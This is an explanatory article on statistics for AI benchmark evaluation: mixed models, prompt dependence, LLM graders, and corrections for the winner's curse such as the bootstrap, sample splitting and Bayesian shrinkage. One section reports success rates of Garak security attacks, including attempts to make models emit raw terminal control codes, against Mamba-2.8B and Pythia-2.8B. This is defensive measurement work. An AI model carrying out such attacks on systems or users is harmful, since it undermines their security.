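For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*. These describe the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects. Some effects, such as each question's difficulty, are treated as random draws from a common distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates were close to the simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. NIST notes that the narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data.

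The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of systems averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On "Penguins in a Table", they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, while the reverse was true on "Formal Fallacies". Repeated attempts would therefore reduce noise more on "Formal Fallacies", while additional questions would help more on "Penguins in a Table".

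Mixed models can be fitted with or without priors. NIST's summary gives confidence intervals and mentions no priors, which suggests that the fitting was not Bayesian. The analysis compares given systems and does not correct for picking the best of many configurations, but its distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy is still useful for that problem. If an evaluator repeats 200 tasks so often that every configuration's benchmark accuracy is known exactly, the winner on those tasks is certain, but part of its lead may come from tasks that happen to suit it. The winner's curse would still affect estimates of generalized accuracy, and error bars for benchmark accuracy would not show this.

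In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a related method to combine benchmarks. It was inspired by *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of systems and the difficulty of tasks together. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard tools for item response theory were built for human exams. AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and more questions, and the systems' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

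### When similar tasks count as separate evidence

Mixed models usually treat questions as independent once their difficulty is accounted for. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, argue that many benchmark questions (the "prompts" of their title) are too similar for this assumption to hold. A system that fails one question will probably fail a rewording of it too, so the second result adds little information.

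Correlation between task results can make the winner's curse worse. Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example fell into 40 groups of five, and each configuration always passed or failed a whole group. The standard error would rise from 3.46 points to 7.75, and the expected excess for the best of 20 equal configurations would rise from 6.5 points to 14.5.

Llewellyn and colleagues group items by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent similar texts by nearby points. All items in a group share one success rate, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The number of groups, S, is unknown, and its prior is centered on about half the number of items. For each S, a clustering algorithm forms the groups, and the marginal likelihood then has an exact formula:

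p(results | S) = C × product over groups of B(1 + successes, 1 + failures),

where B is the beta function and C is a constant that does not depend on the grouping. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for S.

The formula contains an Occam penalty because each additional group adds another success rate to average over. Suppose a system succeeds in 13 of 25 runs on one item and 12 of 25 on another. The Bayes factor favors one shared success rate by 2.8 to 1. If the counts are 20 and 8, it favors separate rates by more than 100 to 1.

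Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. They ran every attack 25 times against two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The estimates changed most for attacks that try to make the model output raw terminal control codes. The table gives the success rates of these attacks, with 95% intervals for the ordinary average and credible intervals for the other estimates.

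| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 31% (22–40%) | 21% (13–28%) |
| Groups based on embeddings | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| Groups labeled by people | 20% (20–20%) | 23% (23–24%) |

Mamba looks 10 points more vulnerable than Pythia in the ordinary average and 2 points more vulnerable after grouping by embeddings, but less vulnerable with human labels. On the other three sets, grouping by embeddings moved the estimates by at most 3 points.

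The averages change because the method gives every group equal weight, however many items it contains. Equal weighting makes sense if the benchmark's designers happened to write many versions of one attack, but not if real attackers would also use that attack more often. The narrow intervals describe the average success rate over the groups in this benchmark, so they don't include the uncertainty from having drawn these groups rather than others. In NIST's terms, they are closer to intervals for benchmark accuracy.

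Grouping reduced the average prediction error on held-out items by 4% to 73%. The researchers divided the items so that each human-labeled group was represented across the splits, so this tests predictions on new items about familiar topics. They also estimate that treating all items as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method analyzes one system at a time and does not address how to choose a configuration, but an evaluator choosing one could use it to get a more realistic standard error.

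### The grader as a variable

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, include the grader in the statistical model. Their basic equation is

underlying score = average + grader effect + system effect + effect of this grader with this system.

Estimated cutpoints then convert the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10. The grader effect measures leniency, and the last term can show whether a grader favors answers from its own model family. Another version draws individual grader effects from separate distributions for human and AI graders, so the evaluator can compare the two groups.

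All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect rather than how real graders behave. In one, the usual measure of agreement between graders was below zero, but agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency. This was because the graders disagreed mostly about how generous to be, and less about which answers were better.

Dubois and colleagues also describe a better test of equivalence than checking whether intervals overlap. The evaluator chooses a range of differences too small to matter, and declares two graders equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that range. A common default is 0.18 either way on the log-odds scale, or about 4 percentage points for a success rate near 60%. That would be too wide for comparing the 20 prompts, whose true scores probably differ by less.

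Trying several graders and publishing the highest score is another form of choosing the best configuration. If every grader scored the same answers, an evaluator could use this framework to estimate how much of the highest score came from a lenient grader. The framework does not correct for the search across graders, since all its examples estimate the effects of graders chosen beforehand.

### What the published priors would do to a winner

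A model's protection against errors from multiple comparisons depends on its prior for the differences. Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no adjustment because one model estimates all the parameters together, but that alone is not enough. The following table applies three priors from the institute's two papers to the running example, treating its 20 configurations as the systems or domains in those papers. Near a 60% success rate, a difference of 0.1 on the log-odds scale is about 2.4 percentage points.

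| Prior on the log-odds scale | Estimate for the 68% winner | Bayes factor for differences |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown spread, half-normal with scale 0.1 (HiBayES, first two examples) | 61.5% | 1.1 |
| Unknown spread, half-normal with scale 0.5 (HiBayES, systems in the third example) | 62.1% | 0.33 |
| Spread fixed at 1 (grader framework, basic version) | 67.8% | 6 × 10^−12 |

With the first two priors, the model estimates from the scores how much the configurations differ, and this removes most of the winner's 8-point lead. The third prior treats the configurations as independent and implies expected differences of about 24 points, so it corrects almost none of the winner's curse. An evaluator could use either kind of prior in the same software and estimate all 20 scores at once.

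Non-Bayesian mixed models often estimate each system's effect without shrinkage and then correct the significance tests. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) does this for language models that answered yes/no questions about 200 papers, using Dunnett's test to correct for several comparisons with one baseline system. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) varies part of the setup, including access to search, and corrects its main tests for false discoveries. Like the Bonferroni correction, these methods do not lower the best score.

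Two other studies come closer to addressing how to select among many options. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares algorithms that predict the time until an event. Its Bayesian mixed model includes the model selection strategy as a factor, so it can compare these strategies as well as the algorithms. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) ranks 1,488 evaluation setups by the average of three reliability measures and picks the highest. Choosing by reliability avoids favoring setups merely because they produce high scores. However, the winning setup's estimated reliability is probably too high, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

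### Choosing between statistical models

Evaluators mostly choose between statistical models by how well each should predict new results. HiBayES uses the *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC). On the scale where higher is better,

WAIC = sum of ln(average likelihood of each result) − sum of the variances of its log likelihood,

where the averages and variances run over the posterior, not over the prior as in the marginal likelihood. The second sum is a penalty for flexibility.

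Dubois and colleagues use WAIC and leave-one-out prediction. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an evaluation of research agents that accounts for the scaffold, also ranks its statistical models by leave-one-out prediction.

Published evaluations from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to use Bayes factors to test whether configurations differ. Llewellyn and colleagues' model uses the marginal likelihood to compare different numbers of task groups. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, comes closer to testing hypotheses about scores. It uses six OpenAI systems as reference points to divide the range of ability into seven intervals, then calculates the posterior probability that a new system belongs in each. With 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most probable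 interval had a probability of at least 65% for the systems tested, but with 10 or fewer this dropped below 50%. The ratio of two intervals' likelihoods is a Bayes factor, but it includes no Occam penalty because the intervals have no adjustable parameters.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses Bayes factors to compare theories of human thinking that AI agents proposed. But its main text relies on predictive scores, and according to the paper, some of the marginal likelihoods may be underestimates.

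One reason to prefer predictive criteria is that evaluators usually want to know how a system will perform in future, which Luettgau and colleagues give as a basic aim of statistical modeling. Another is that common default priors, such as the one in the last row of the table above, are too wide for Bayes factors. Posterior probabilities of statistical models also assume that one of the candidates is true, as *BayesFlow 2* (2026) notes, and few evaluators would claim that a model of benchmark scores is true. Software can also compute WAIC from the posterior draws it has already produced, while a marginal likelihood usually needs a separate and less stable calculation.

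*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) compares four Bayesian models that infer the quality of a language model's answers from the ratings that a few users leave. In some cases the simplest model predicted held-out data best but still estimated the true quality inaccurately. The users who left ratings were unrepresentative, and a model can predict their ratings well without correcting for that bias.

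Choosing among many statistical models by their predictive scores can also lead to overfitting. The institute's *HiBayES* software is intended for use after an evaluator has explored the data and proposed candidate models. Exploration can reveal real structure, such as GAIA's mixture of always-solved and never-solved tasks, but it can also suggest a model that fits chance patterns in the same data. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the statistical model on one set of results and applying it unchanged to the next. The software's repeatable analysis pipelines make this easier.

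## Bayesian corrections compared with held-out tasks and resampling

Evaluators can also correct a selected score without a prior, either by testing the winner on tasks not used to choose it or by resampling the existing scores to estimate how much selection inflated the winner's. One simulation compared these methods with a Bayesian correction on the same data, and the Bayesian correction removed the least bias. The likely cause is its prior, which fit a leaderboard of very different AI systems poorly but might fit 20 configurations of one system much better.

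### Choosing on one half of the tasks and scoring on the other

In *sample splitting*, the evaluator randomly splits the tasks in half, picks the configuration that scores highest on one half, and reports that configuration's score on the other half. Luck on the tasks used for choosing can't raise the reported score, so that score is right on average, no matter how many configurations the evaluator tried.

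However, the reported score is noisier. In the running example, each half has 100 tasks, so the standard error rises from 3.46 points to 4.90. The selected configuration is also worse on average. With a true spread of 2 points, the winner on 100 tasks has an average true score of 61.4%, compared with 61.9% for the winner on all 200.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in experiments that compare versions of a product. They call the gap between the best option's true score and the chosen option's true score *regret*. For two options whose true scores differ by Δ,

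expected regret = Δ × Φ(−Δ / standard error of the difference).

If one configuration is truly 5 points better than another, an evaluator with 200 tasks picks the worse one 15% of the time, for an average regret of 0.8 points. With 100 tasks, these figures rise to 24% and 1.2 points. *MUSE* (2025), which proposes a design for such experiments, also found in simulations that splitting the tasks produced more wrong winners and larger squared errors.

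*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. The two selected configurations may differ, though, and the average then describes the selection procedure rather than any one configuration. Repeating the random split makes the result more stable, but only up to a point, because every split reuses the same data. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) reports simulations in which using more than about 30 splits brought little improvement.

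Splitting is limited more by the number of tasks than by the number of runs, because only the winner has to attempt the held-out tasks. In the running example, it would take 2,100 runs instead of 4,000. An evaluator with 390 tasks could use the full 4,000 runs by testing all 20 configurations on 190 tasks and the winner on the other 200. The choice would be almost as good as before, and the reported score would have the original standard error of 3.46 points with no winner's curse.

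### Redrawing fewer tasks than the benchmark has

The *bootstrap* estimates the winner's curse from the existing score table, so it needs no held-out tasks. It draws tasks from the table at random, with replacement, and keeps each task's results for all configurations together. It then finds the winning configuration on the redrawn tasks and subtracts that configuration's score on the full table from its score on the redrawn tasks. The average difference over thousands of redraws is the estimate.

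The standard bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the table contains, tends to correct too little. It uses the measured scores as the true scores, but noise has already spread the measured scores apart. In the running example, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, while the estimated standard deviation of the true scores is 2. Luck is therefore less likely to decide the winner in a redraw than in the real evaluation.

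Drawing fewer tasks reduces this problem. It makes each redraw noisier, so the gaps between the measured scores matter less, and the result is then scaled back to the full number of tasks. With N tasks in the table and m in each redraw,

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's redrawn score − its score on all N tasks).

A common choice for m is N^0.9, which gives 117 tasks out of 200. If the other 19 scores in the running example are roughly normally distributed, the standard bootstrap would deduct about 4 points from the winner's 68%, and the bootstrap with 117 tasks would deduct almost 5. The hierarchical model with a 2-point spread deducts 6.

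Very small redraws cause the opposite error by hiding real differences. *SOTA or Luck?*, the leaderboard study mentioned earlier, shows this with two simulated systems tested on 500 tasks. When their true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and redraws of 268 tasks reduced the error to 0.22. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the better system almost always won, so there was practically no excess to remove. The bootstrap still deducted 0.18 points with redraws of 268 tasks and 0.82 with redraws of 41.

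No rule gives the best m for every table. The researchers proved that the smaller bootstrap removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, but the proof assumes that systems are either exactly equal or separated by a fixed gap. In their simulations with unequal systems, the power of 0.9 gave errors within 8% of the best choice's. It did worse when all the systems were equal, with errors about 50% larger than the best choice's for 100 systems.

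### McLatchie and Vehtari's order-statistic correction

The bootstrap requires the results for every task. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) presents a quicker method that needs only one number per candidate. The method is meant for choosing between statistical models by leave-one-out predictive score, where repeating the whole analysis many times can take days.

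An *order statistic* is the value at a given position in a sorted list, such as the largest of K draws. The method measures each candidate's lead over a baseline and estimates the standard deviation of these leads from the upper half of the list. If no candidate is truly better than the baseline, the largest lead should be about

threshold = standard deviation of the leads × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability q. For 20 candidates the multiplier is 1.96, slightly above the exact average of 1.87. If the largest lead is below the threshold, McLatchie and Vehtari treat the candidates as practically equivalent and recommend combining them instead of picking one.

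Applying the same calculation to the 20 configurations, with the 60% average as the baseline, gives a threshold of 1.96 × 4.0, or 7.8 points. The winner's lead of 8 points is just above this threshold, so it is only weak evidence that the winner is better.

The test estimates noise from the spread of the candidates' scores, so real differences between candidates also raise the threshold. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of 6.1 and the threshold would be 11.9, slightly more than the typical winner's lead of 11.4. The test can therefore detect one configuration that stands apart from the rest, but it can't distinguish a group with large, normally distributed differences from a group with none.

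McLatchie and Vehtari first tested the formula on simulated regressions with 100 observations, comparing a baseline with many models that each added one useless predictor. They ran 100 repetitions for each number of candidates, and the best candidate's average lead over the baseline closely matched the formula. The bias was negligible with two candidates but substantial with 100.

McLatchie and Vehtari then considered *forward search*, which adds predictors one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the score most. The bias accumulates because this selection is repeated at each step. When a step's lead is below the threshold, their correction subtracts 1.5 times the threshold from that lead. The factor is above 1 because data that make a cross-validated score look too good tend to make the model's real predictions worse. They based its size on a correlation of about −0.8 in a single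 published example and call the choice heuristic. The factor has no clear justification for pass/fail scores.

In a simulated search over 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered, the corrected scores stopped improving at about the point where real performance did. With only 100 observations, the correction was still too small. On four real data sets, it was sometimes too small for models with few predictors, and on one of the sets, of sonar signals, it was too large. It was still useful for deciding when to stop the search. It selected slightly smaller models than an established method that needs more computation, and they predicted about equally well.

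The method assumes that the candidates' scores are independent and roughly normal in the upper tail. McLatchie and Vehtari provide a check for tails that are too heavy, which needs at least 10 candidates. If the check fails, they advise using the bootstrap or nested cross-validation instead. They also suggest that a hierarchical model of the candidates' scores might improve the method.

### The top scores of 14 leaderboards

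*SOTA or Luck?* applies the smaller bootstrap to public leaderboards of AI systems. Its method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), corrects the score at every rank and uses the same redraws to estimate how secure each rank is. Across 14 benchmarks, with 5,000 redraws each, the researchers estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven benchmarks.

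| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Estimated excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

The number of systems matters less here than the formula for equally good candidates predicts. If all 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and had independent noise, the best score would be almost 5 points too high. The actual bias is smaller because most of the systems were too weak to win by luck, and the top systems were scored on the same tasks, so their noise was not independent. The two largest corrections are for benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

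Even an excess of 0.90 points is large compared with the gains on a leaderboard. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.90. Two systems shared the top score in the audited snapshot. In the redraws, they came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26.4%. RULER puts 13 systems in the leading group, whose order the tasks can't determine.

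The 0.90 is an average over the two tied leaders. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, but it depends on the size of the redraws and rises to 1.91 points when the power is lowered from the default of 0.9 to 0.4. On all 14 benchmarks, the default gave the smallest correction of the powers tried, so the audit's figures are at the low end of what the method can produce.

Tasks from the same code repository may also be related. Allowing for this on SWE-bench Verified raised the first-place correction only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On the telecom tasks, a similar adjustment for issue type raised it from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although there were only three types.

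### Checking the correction on unused halves

The researchers also tested RULER with sample splitting. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the systems and computed the correction on one half, then scored the top-ranked system on the other.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average difference between the winner's scores on the two halves from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. These differences are larger than those in the audit because halving the tasks increases the noise.

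The correction failed in some cases, which the average does not show. It left 3.22 of the original 7.83 points of error on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks. It made the error larger in magnitude on the telecom tasks, from 0.22 to −0.41 points, and on LiveBench as a whole, from 0.24 to −0.61. These last two leaderboards had a clear leader, and the bootstrap deducts too much when there is one.

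### A simulation with known true scores

A system's true score can't be known from a real benchmark, so the researchers also built a simulation. They fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results that gave each of the 173 systems an ability and each task a difficulty. They left out the 28 tasks that either every system or no system had solved. They then used the model to generate 100 artificial benchmarks of 472 tasks each, in which difficult tasks were difficult for every system.

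They corrected the winner's score in four ways. For the empirical Bayes correction, they fitted a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the scores of all 173 systems and used it as the prior for each one. They used a more elaborate splitting correction than the one described above. They averaged the gap between the halves over 200 random splits, multiplied it by √½ to allow for the larger number of tasks in the full benchmark, and subtracted the result from the winner's full score.

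The *root mean squared error* in the table is the square root of the average squared error, so it reflects both bias and variation from one benchmark to the next.

| Correction | Average error of the winner's score (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Standard bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
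| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |

The smaller bootstrap removed about 85% of the bias, while empirical Bayes removed only 22%. Splitting left the least bias, but its correction varied more from one benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29 for the smaller bootstrap, so its root mean squared error was higher. The average errors have standard errors of about 0.15 points, so the simulation doesn't establish that splitting is less biased than the smaller bootstrap, only that both are much less biased than this version of empirical Bayes.

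The methods differ much less in total error, because most of the remaining error is noise in the winner's own score. The simpler form of splitting would probably have done worse than no correction by this measure, because a score on only 236 held-out tasks would have a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, more than the 1.97 points of the uncorrected score.

### Why empirical Bayes removed so little

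The paper doesn't explain this result, but the width of the prior is a likely cause. The prior had to cover the whole leaderboard, from very weak systems to the leaders. Noise of about 2 points is tiny compared with that range, so the method treats nearly all of a leader's advantage as real.

A rough calculation shows how wide the prior may have been. The average correction was 0.32 points. If the prior was centered on 50% and the winner scored about 80%, the method moved the winner only 1% of the way towards the center. For 472 tasks, this implies a prior with a standard deviation of about 20 points. (The center is an assumption, since the paper doesn't report the fitted prior.)

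The size of the winner's curse depends on how close the leaders' scores are, which a prior fitted to all the systems may misrepresent. A smooth prior with a spread of 20 points is nearly flat over the few points that separate the leaders. Under this prior, true scores slightly above the winner's observed score are almost as plausible as true scores slightly below it, although there may be no systems with true scores that high. As with the flat prior discussed earlier, most of the winner's curse then remains.

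The empirical Bayes correction also ignored the dependence between systems tested on the same tasks. This probably isn't why it corrected too little, because treating shared noise as independent increases shrinkage in the running example.

The researchers limit their conclusion to this particular empirical Bayes method. They didn't test a hierarchical model that allows for shared task difficulty, or a prior that describes the leading group separately. The result is good evidence against fitting one broad prior to a varied leaderboard, but not against Bayesian correction in general.

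### Whether 20 configurations of one system would fare better

A prior fitted to 20 rewordings of one prompt would be much narrower, because the rewordings probably have similar true scores. If those scores have a spread of 2 points and the standard error is 3.46, shrinkage removes 75% of a configuration's lead, compared with about 1% in the leaderboard calculation.

Kessler and colleagues provide evidence that shrinkage works well when estimates are mostly noise. They used thousands of A/B tests at Amazon, each of which showed a random group of customers a changed version of a shopping page or service. They fitted a normal prior to the earlier half of the tests and used it to shrink the estimates from the later half. To measure accuracy, they split the data within each test and compared the estimate from one part with the result from the other. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by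 more than 80%, because the noise was far larger than the true differences between tests.

The improvement came even though the data were inconsistent with the fitted normal model. However, the figure covers all the later tests, not just the winners, and the prior came from thousands of earlier results. An evaluator with 20 configurations has much less information about the true spread. Berman and colleagues warn that empirical Bayes is unreliable with few options for this reason, and that it can underestimate an option far better than the rest.

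The next table shows how much the prior matters in the running example. It gives the root mean squared error in estimating the winner's true score, over many searches with 20 configurations, 200 tasks and independent noise.

| Method | True spread of 2 points | True spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Selected score, uncorrected | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Choosing on 100 tasks, scoring on the other 100 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
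| Shrinkage, prior spread of 2 points | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Shrinkage, prior spread of 5 points | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Shrinkage is far more accurate than splitting when the prior is right, but it can be less accurate than no correction when the prior is too narrow. The error from splitting is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the true spread, so it is relatively large when the configurations hardly differ. With a true spread of 2 points, an evaluator who ignored the winner's score and reported the 60% average would have an error of only 2.6 points.

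The bootstrap falls between the two. Subtracting the exact average excess from every winner's score would leave an error of 2.3 points with a true spread of 2 points and 3.0 with a spread of 5. A real bootstrap has to estimate the excess, so it would usually do somewhat worse. A Bayesian correction would therefore probably have a much better chance with twenty similar configurations than it had with 173 different systems, provided the evaluator has a good idea of the true spread. No simulation of this kind has yet compared all these methods on configurations of one AI system.

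### Which correction suits which search

Berman and colleagues found that no method was best for every purpose. To pick the winner, they recommend taking the highest score on all the data. To estimate its value, they favor cross-fitting when the options are similar and bias matters most, and the uncorrected score when one option is far ahead. In a simulation based on real product experiments with 2 to 10 options, they recommend empirical Bayes for the lowest squared error. That simulation mixed options that had no effect with others that had small effects, as a set of reworded prompts might.

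When tasks are scarce, a hierarchical model makes better use of the data than holding half of the tasks back. It is especially suitable for many similar configurations, because their scores can be used to estimate the true spread. If the evaluator has the full score table but no good basis for a prior, the smaller bootstrap is a reasonable alternative. It automatically preserves the dependence between configurations, whereas a hierarchical model does so only if the analyst includes it.

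When evaluation runs are expensive, methods that reuse existing results have an advantage. The bootstrap and the hierarchical model need only computation, and the order-statistic threshold needs only a simple calculation. If new tasks are available, though, testing only the winner on them adds few runs. In the running example, testing it on another 200 tasks would increase the number of runs by 5%.

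Fresh tasks are the best protection when nobody knows how many configurations were tried. Bootstraps and hierarchical models use only the scores in the table. RULER corrects for the choice among 173 published entries, but not for private variants that a developer tested before submitting one. A score on fresh tasks requires no record of the search, even if a program rewrote the prompt hundreds of times in response to failures.

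Held-out tasks protect against overfitting only while they stay out of the search. An evaluator who dislikes the held-out score, changes the prompt and retests on the same tasks is selecting on them too. If several configurations must take the final test, the evaluator can shrink their held-out scores or use a method such as SIREN, which keeps the questions used for weighting separate from those used for measurement.

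An evaluator who runs many searches can also use held-out tasks to check a Bayesian correction, as Kessler and colleagues did. The prior is too wide if the shrunken estimates are consistently above the winners' scores on fresh tasks, and too narrow if they are consistently below. One search gives little evidence of either, because a single held-out score is so noisy.

### Leaked answers and unrepresentative tasks

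All of these methods correct for luck in the sample of tasks and assume that the tasks are sound. If a system's training data included the benchmark's answers, its scores will be too high on both halves of a split and in every bootstrap resample. A hierarchical model will treat the inflated scores as real ability, particularly if every configuration of the system benefits equally.

Unrepresentative tasks cause a similar problem. If a benchmark contains only short programming exercises, so does any random half of it. Agreement between the halves shows that a score would hold up on more tasks of the same kind, but gives no information about long projects. To find out how a configuration performs on them, or whether leaked answers raised its score, the evaluator needs new tasks from a different source.
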